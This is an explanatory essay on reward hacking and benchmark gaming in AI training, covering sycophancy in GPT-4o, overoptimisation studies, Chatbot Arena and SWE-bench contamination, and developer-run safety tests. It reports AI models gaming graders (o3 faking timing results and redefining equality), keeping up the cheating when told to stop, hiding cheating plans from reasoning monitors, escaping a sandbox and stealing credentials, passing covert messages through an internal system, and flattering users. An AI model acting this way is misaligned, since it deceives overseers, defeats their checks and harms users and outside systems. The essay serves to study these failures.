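A language model in training has no pay, career or reputation to lose, yet it can game a score much as Wells Fargo's bankers did. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses and gives each one a score, called the training signal or reward. Software then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

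Human ratings are expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. For coding tasks, the reward can come from a program that checks whether the code works. Either way, the reward is an imperfect substitute for something harder to observe. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

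Training can produce gaming without any planning by the model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 happens to exploit a bug in the scoring program, and each round of training raises the odds of such an answer by 20%. Exploits would make up 0.6% of answers after 10 rounds, 4% after 20, 60% after 40 and 98% after 60. A developer who inspected the model after 10 rounds would probably think the reward was fine.

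Developers can make a reward matter more by giving it more weight relative to other signals, training on it for longer, or using it to train a more capable model. Weight and duration determine the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly and how long training pushes the score upward, while capability affects which flaws in the reward the model can find.

### Weight: the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

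The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Giving users' feedback more weight in the reward could train a model to flatter. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' feedback gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If feedback makes up 30% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Users' preference for agreement was already a flaw in the feedback, but it does little harm while staff only read the feedback or while other signals outweigh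 it.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company thought several of them, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, may have contributed. The case therefore suggests that the weight given to a reward signal matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that weight.

OpenAI's checks failed to catch the new model's sycophancy before its release. The company let a small number of users try the model and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test, so it was a poor check. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their opinion depended less on the new reward signal, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to back it up, and it released the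 update because users seemed to like it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an odd case that also began with a narrow reward. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more, and OpenAI then used some of their outputs to train new models, which strengthened the habit.

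### Duration: the best of 100 answers

The simplest way to optimise a score is to have a model write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. Taking the best of 1,000 answers puts more pressure on the score than taking the best of ten.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, true quality makes up half of the winning score on average, or about 1.8. If the scores had no error, the chosen answer's true quality would average about 2.5.

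The winning answer's score is higher than its true quality, but selecting by score still helps. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the winner's true quality averages 2.7. If all errors behaved like this, a developer could optimise as hard as they liked, and the only downside would be the computing time used.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when answers are optimised against a reward model. Using human judges would have required too many ratings, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements, then optimised answers against a proxy while tracking both scores. As the proxy score kept rising, the true score rose at first and then fell.

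For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The divergence for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found a similar curve for reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of d in place of the last d.

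Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons remained more accurate under optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. The "true" score in these experiments also came from a model, so the results show how a proxy diverges from that model under optimization, but not how far the model's scores differ from human judgments.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that normally distributed error can't produce a falling curve. In the best-of-100 example, a higher score always means higher quality on average, so something else must cause the fall at the top of the range.

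### When errors have heavy tails

One candidate is heavy-tailed error, in which huge errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a case where true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection became stricter, the average true quality of the chosen items rose, then fell sharply to what it would have been without selection.

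Among the very top scorers, a higher score went with lower quality. With the power law used for the graphs, errors above any large threshold average about 1.67 times the threshold. To score at least 10, an item with a true quality of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 15, so the items of this quality that reach 10 have an average score of 16. An item with a true quality of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 16.7, so the worse items that reach 10 have a higher average score, 16.7.

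When a score's error is heavy-tailed, a high overall correlation between score and quality does little to make strict selection safe. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for this case, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 is safe for choosing the top 14% of items, but not a smaller share. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If true quality has a heavier tail than the error, however, outstanding scores mostly come from outstanding items, and strict selection works very well.

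In practice, a bug in a scoring program can cause a rare, huge error. Suppose that in the best-of-n example, one answer in 1,000 exploits a bug and scores 20, although its true quality is 0, the average for all answers.

| Number of answers | Average true quality of the winner, no bug | Chance that at least one answer exploits the bug | Average true quality of the winner, with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
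| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

The bug is the same in every row. With ten answers to choose from, its effect is barely detectable, but with 10,000 it cancels all the benefit of selection. Campbell thought something similar happened to achievement tests, although in this case nobody has a motive to game the measure.

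### Later work on how far to optimise

The fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Such training tends to make answers longer, but correcting for length did not remove the problem.

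Optimising a flawed reward does not always end up lowering the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised flawed rewards in small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the tasks and the flaws, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in language models, but it shows that a flawed measure can often be optimised heavily without lowering the true reward. They also devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop, though it can stop training while the true reward could still improve.

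How far developers can safely go depends on how much human feedback they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. The logarithm makes this limit severe. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so a thousand times as much data only doubles how far the model can usefully move, and raises the best achievable gain by about 41%. The square-root-of-log pattern closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model standing in for people.

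Some evidence also comes from a commercial model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's o3 model to hold beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested it where these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored what the grading program rewarded, and more so as training went on.

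### Capability: cheating on coding tasks

A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long software tasks, gives examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked o3 to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the right answer came out true.

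METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder. It also thinks it may have missed many cases.

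Instructions made little difference. METR took one RE-Bench task, added different sentences to the prompt, and ran o3 20 times with each:

| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve the task the way its designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the result will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

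With only 20 runs per prompt, most of these differences could be chance. Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, and its answer was no every time. METR had also paid people to attempt the tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

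Measurements from 2026 conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often. In two of the comparisons in Rogero's review, they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. In a third, more capable models cheated less. Earlier, Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of model trained against the same reward model, and the larger one over-optimised no more than the smaller. There is better evidence that more capable models cheat in more elaborate ways. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one METR task set, using various complicated methods to steal the grading criteria.

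Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much, which fits the evidence on target tension. On one benchmark in Rogero's review, models that did not cheat on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that cheating is common when AIs work for a long time on very difficult tasks, though this is one researcher's experience and not a measured rate.

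Researchers can also give models tasks that have no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an April 2026 Anthropic report, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were the lowest among the models Anthropic compared. The instruction nearly halved the cheating, so METR's discouraging result for o3 doesn't hold for every model.

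### What a model learns from cheating

Reward hacking can spread to other behaviour, whereas a teacher who alters answer sheets doesn't usually go on to commit unrelated crimes. In November 2025, according to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that had learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

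In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments (tasks with automatic scoring) that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

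The comparison is cleaner than any available for Atlanta or Wells Fargo, because both versions were the same model until the hackable training began. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the flaws in the environments and how much from the long training itself. A copy trained for just as long on sound environments would help to separate the two. The model trained on hackable environments behaved well in tests with no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or pursue reward beyond the immediate task. Its misbehavior was narrower than a general tendency toward wrongdoing, which would let it escape many ordinary checks.

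A milder case occurred in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, reports that some training environments had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside that training.

### What lowered the rates

The most dependable remedy is to repair the scoring. After finding the credential problem, Anthropic audited every environment of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated during training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, but this doesn't show that the removal worked, because the removal applied only to later training runs. Repairs can be incomplete. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents built on Qwen, a family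 of Chinese models, tried to get around the block with other commands.

Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating is risky. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for plans to cheat. In OpenAI's experiments, however, when the reward depended partly on the monitor's findings, models could learn to keep cheating while leaving the plan out of their reasoning. Wells Fargo's funding rate was likewise a useful check until the bank began to pay people according to it. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, without penalising the model for what the monitor finds.

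In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so it can exploit a flaw without disobeying. In Anthropic's study, this did more than human feedback to stop the behaviour from spreading, though it isn't meant to stop the reward hacking itself. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it.

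Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. That seems likely for tasks where checking the work is harder than doing it, since developers can only fix flaws that someone notices.

### Where the comparison with institutions fails

The teacher in the earlier example altered answers only when the gain outweighed her conscience and the risk of punishment. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to weigh such things, and it works whether or not the model has anything like fear or desire. It is closer to Braganza's simulation, in which newcomers copied whoever scored well. Many people won't cheat even when they could do so safely, but a model has only whatever restraint its training has given it.

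Habits learned this way can outlast the reward. o3 cheated on METR's tests even though its scores had no effect on it. METR's explanation is that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and that the tests were similar enough to bring out the same behaviour. Lowering the stakes after training would therefore not solve the problem. By contrast, the effect of the Kenyan teachers' prizes on exam scores faded once the prizes ended.

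Unlike Ryazan's false meat receipts, reward hacking doesn't need accomplices, because a scoring program accepts whatever satisfies its rules. But models can cooperate, as OpenAI discovered in 2026. Rogero describes how the company's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control.

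Unlike the other institutions described so far, developers can undo a training run. Chicago could not give pupils back the years in which teachers changed their answers. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, although this did not help people who had already acted on the withdrawn version's advice. A company can also pause training while it looks for the cause. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning after seeing what its models were learning from its training data.

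Retraining on the same reward would probably bring back the same behaviour, so someone has to find the flaw first. OpenAI learned that its models had taken over an internal system only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

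## AI benchmarks and leaderboards

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers write benchmarks to compare models and see which methods work. During training, a model can learn to game its reward without anyone wanting it to, but the developer does want a good benchmark score, because it helps sell the model.

SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, began in 2023 as a research tool. Within about two years, OpenAI and Anthropic were including scores on a version of it among their headline results when they released a model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how others then use such scores. Trade journalists treat them as proof that a model is ready for business use, and sales staff put them in presentations. A survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies found that outside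 benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. An engineering director who sees "70%" on a slide may reorganise a team around the product without looking at the benchmark.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, became the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site opened in May 2023, and two years later it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena.

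A simple percentage of wins would favour models that met weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength π. The chance that A beats B is:

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

If A has a strength of 2 and B a strength of 1, A should win two-thirds of their battles. If B is also twice as strong as C, A is four times as strong as C and should win 80% of the time, even if the two have never been paired in a battle. The site converts strengths into ratings on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

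The votes show which answer visitors preferred. Visitors can't always tell which answer is more accurate, and they may like one for its tone or layout. Developers had a reason to exploit this flaw in the ratings once a high rank brought publicity.

### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta claimed a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The rating put that version in second place, but Meta had released a different one.

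LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) found that the version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised entries and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. When LMArena tested the version people could download, it ranked below several older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AIChief (2025).

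Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* still ranks the public version a respectable 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index covers skills such as mathematics, so it can't show exactly how much the Arena rating exaggerated the model's quality, but it doesn't support a second-place ranking.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The published battles support his account, though he was criticising a company he was leaving. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Staff therefore had a lot to lose from getting caught, as well as from a poor result.

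### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

Meta had also tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the site in the month before the release, plus 16 on its separate ranking for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers identified the models by prompting each one for its developer's name, which can produce mistakes. Developers saw the results privately and did not have to publish them all.

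This can raise a rating even if every variant is identical. Suppose a developer submits copies of one model whose true rating is 1300. If each copy plays 1,200 battles against evenly matched opponents, chance moves its measured rating up or down with a standard error of about 10 points. The developer publishes only the highest result:

| Identical copies tested | Average rating of the best one |
|---|---|
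| 1 | 1300 |
| 2 | 1306 |
| 10 | 1315 |
| 27 | 1320 |
| 50 | 1322 |

The remedy is to collect more votes on the published copy. On average, 1,200 more votes would halve the advantage. With 10,800 more instead, the advantage gained by testing 27 copies would fall from 20 points to 2.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked, to the live LMArena site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to noise, since the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the better of two results can still get a higher rating from noise.

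The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent gains from its simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above gives about 14, so LMArena is probably right that luck adds little once a model has several thousand votes.

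But real variants differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, argues that choosing a truly better variant is no problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, with the same measurement error as before. The winner's measured rating will be about 36 points above the average variant's true rating. About 11 of those points are luck, which fresh votes will remove, and the other 25 will remain.

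Those 25 points are an improvement for users if the variant won by giving better answers, but longer answers with more emoticons might win just as many votes. Choosing the best of 27 variants by votes is best-of-n sampling with the public in place of a reward model, so it also favours variants that benefit from flaws in the voters' judgement.

### Training on the Arena's questions

Developers with models on the site also receive questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. Old questions help developers prepare because some come up again; 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

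To see how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site, where another AI compared their answers with those of a rival model. They also gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
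|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while academic knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. This resembles the American district whose pupils improved on the official maths test but not on the old one, though ArenaHard and MMLU differ much more than two maths tests do. A chatbot could become more helpful with everyday questions without learning more facts. LMArena also pointed out that an AI judge scored ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much the training would raise a rating based on human votes.

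Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere's models competed on the leaderboard and LMArena was defending its own product. In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to companies, including AI developers. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The company therefore earns money from developers it ranks, although that is not evidence that it has favoured them.

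Arena's rules have improved. Under the policy it updated in April 2026, if developers tested a model before release, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A developer that launches a model on the site before its wider release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if this turns out to be false. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and most of the effect of luck on scores. But developers may still test many variants in private, and Arena gives them conversations from those tests, so they can keep fitting their models to voters' tastes.

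### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Most benchmarks use a fixed list of questions, unlike Chatbot Arena, where the questions change every day. If the questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

Each SWE-bench task consists of a bug report or request from a public software project. The model gets the report and the code from before the programmers' fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, most of which came from the project's programmers. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

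By early 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an investigation of the remaining failures. The company took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

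| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details the task never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features the task never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation". The bug report did not include that name, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail the tests.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model found hard, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible to pass fairly, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that limit.

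A model that has memorized the original fix can score higher. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. Given little more than a task's ID number, Gemini could reproduce the task's description and fix.

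The two faults, unfair tests and training on the answers, made each other worse. When no model had been trained on the answers, an unfair test lowered every model's score and did little harm to the ranking. Once some had, the same test favored models that could reproduce the programmers' choice of name from their training data. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting scores on it. It did not estimate how many points the exposure added.

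### The replacement lasted five months

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI's investigators had found some contamination in it too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then checked this benchmark too and published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July. An automated review followed by a researcher's judgement found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

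Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the top model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests barely checked the requested feature, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. A model that passed all of those and every sound task would have scored about 75%. The top model must therefore also have passed tasks whose instructions were misleading or left out something the tests required, perhaps through good guesses or memorized answers.

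OpenAI had a stake in the decision. Sina (2026), a Chinese news site, reported complaints that the company rejected the benchmark just after a rival model, Grok 4.5, overtook OpenAI. But the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those models exploited the test while taking it, as models do with faulty graders in training, so this is a different problem from contamination.

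Unfair tests do not always spoil a ranking. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone, where 25 of the 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on an unstated name or file location. Parts of the project with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed the scores but left the ranking much the same. A faulty benchmark may therefore still help a buyer compare models, but a buyer who reads a score of 70% as the share of bugs a model can fix will be misled.

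### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The best way to measure contamination would be to write new questions as hard as the old ones, keep them secret, and compare models' scores on the two sets. The new questions would serve as an audit measure, as NAEP did for American state tests.

A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which Ganhotra cites, used HumanEval and MBPP, two well-known sets of short programming exercises. It compared models' results on the exercises most similar to their training data with their results on the least similar ones, and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because the exercises that appear most often online may also be the easiest.

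The size of the gap is unclear for the models of 2026, though developers acknowledge that it exists. In April, OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro with an asterisk and noted evidence of memorisation. Anthropic published its results for Claude Opus 4.7 and reported in a footnote that its checks had flagged some tasks on three versions of SWE-bench.

Scores on private code are much lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models in September on code licensed from companies and not available on the public internet. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. The gap between this and 80.3% is not a reliable measure of contamination, because there were only ten tasks and they were probably harder, involving matters such as billing and tax across several connected systems.

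### Gaming, leakage and real progress

A published score can rise by the same amount whether a model has memorised answers, been fitted to the tastes of Arena voters, or become more capable. These causes should affect other tests differently. Memorised answers raise scores on the old questions but do little for new ones. A model fitted to Arena voters will do well on new questions too, as long as the same kind of people judge the answers. A more capable model should improve on new questions whoever marks them.

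By that standard, much of the recent progress is real. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised knowledge helps little. The best score Epoch AI now lists is 96%. On Epoch's index of many benchmarks, the top model has 173 points and Maverick has 132. Contamination of a few famous tests could not easily explain such a broad improvement. Some of the rise on SWE-bench Pro was probably real too, since leaked answers were rarer there and the score more than tripled.

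Test scores alone can't show whether a developer meant to cheat. Meta acted deliberately at least in that it built a special version of its model for chat and advertised that version's rating. SWE-bench's bug reports and fixes were on public websites that many developers use for training data, so answers could leak even if developers were only careless. Developers had little commercial reason to look for the leak, because finding it could only lower their scores. OpenAI did look, and it published evidence that the leak had reached its own model.

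High stakes can also spoil a benchmark through leakage, even if no one tries to game it. Any benchmark can leak into training data, but people write more about an important one and copy its tasks and solutions to more places where a training program may pick them up.

Keeping the questions secret would prevent most leaks, and developers increasingly report results on private tests of their own. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on one such test, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not disclose the tasks or how it had checked them. With a private test like this, the company that wants a high score also writes the questions and marks the answers.

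## Safety tests that decide whether an AI model is released

AI companies write and grade many of their own safety tests. Some measure what a model can do, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Others, usually called alignment tests, measure how it behaves, for example whether it stays within the permissions its user gave it. The results can now decide whether a company releases a model, what protections it has to add first and whether it continues training the model.

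A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is convenient for the developer. A developer wants its model to rank near the top of a coding leaderboard but score below the danger threshold on a cyberattack test, although the two tests require many of the same skills.

Testers can also get a low score without falsifying anything, by stopping early. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 5% of its attempts. Testers who give it one attempt will probably see it fail. With ten attempts they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and with 100 the chance is over 99%. Companies know about this problem, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as one of those elements an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities.

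### Who sets the threshold, and what crossing it leads to

In all four of the main arrangements, the developer does most of the testing and chooses the threshold:

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who sets the threshold | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, with some outside testers | OpenAI | More safeguards before release, and at the top level during development too |
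| The EU's code of practice | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | The developer, which reports it to the EU's AI Office | The developer must reduce the risk or keep the model off the market |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer's published policy promises |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI, with outside testers for its most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model |

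The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches either one, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI said when it updated the framework that the group bases its advice on two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

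So far, crossing a threshold has changed the conditions of release without preventing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treated three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and the company released them with extra safeguards. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later.

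GPT-5.6's initial release was more restricted, for a reason outside the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs has to define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model before selling it in the EU. It also has to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when it can't find a qualified one. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

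California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This gives developers a legal reason to prefer a vague policy, since they can break the law by missing a strict promise but not by making a weak one.

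### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how well the idea transfers from the industries that already use it to advanced AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

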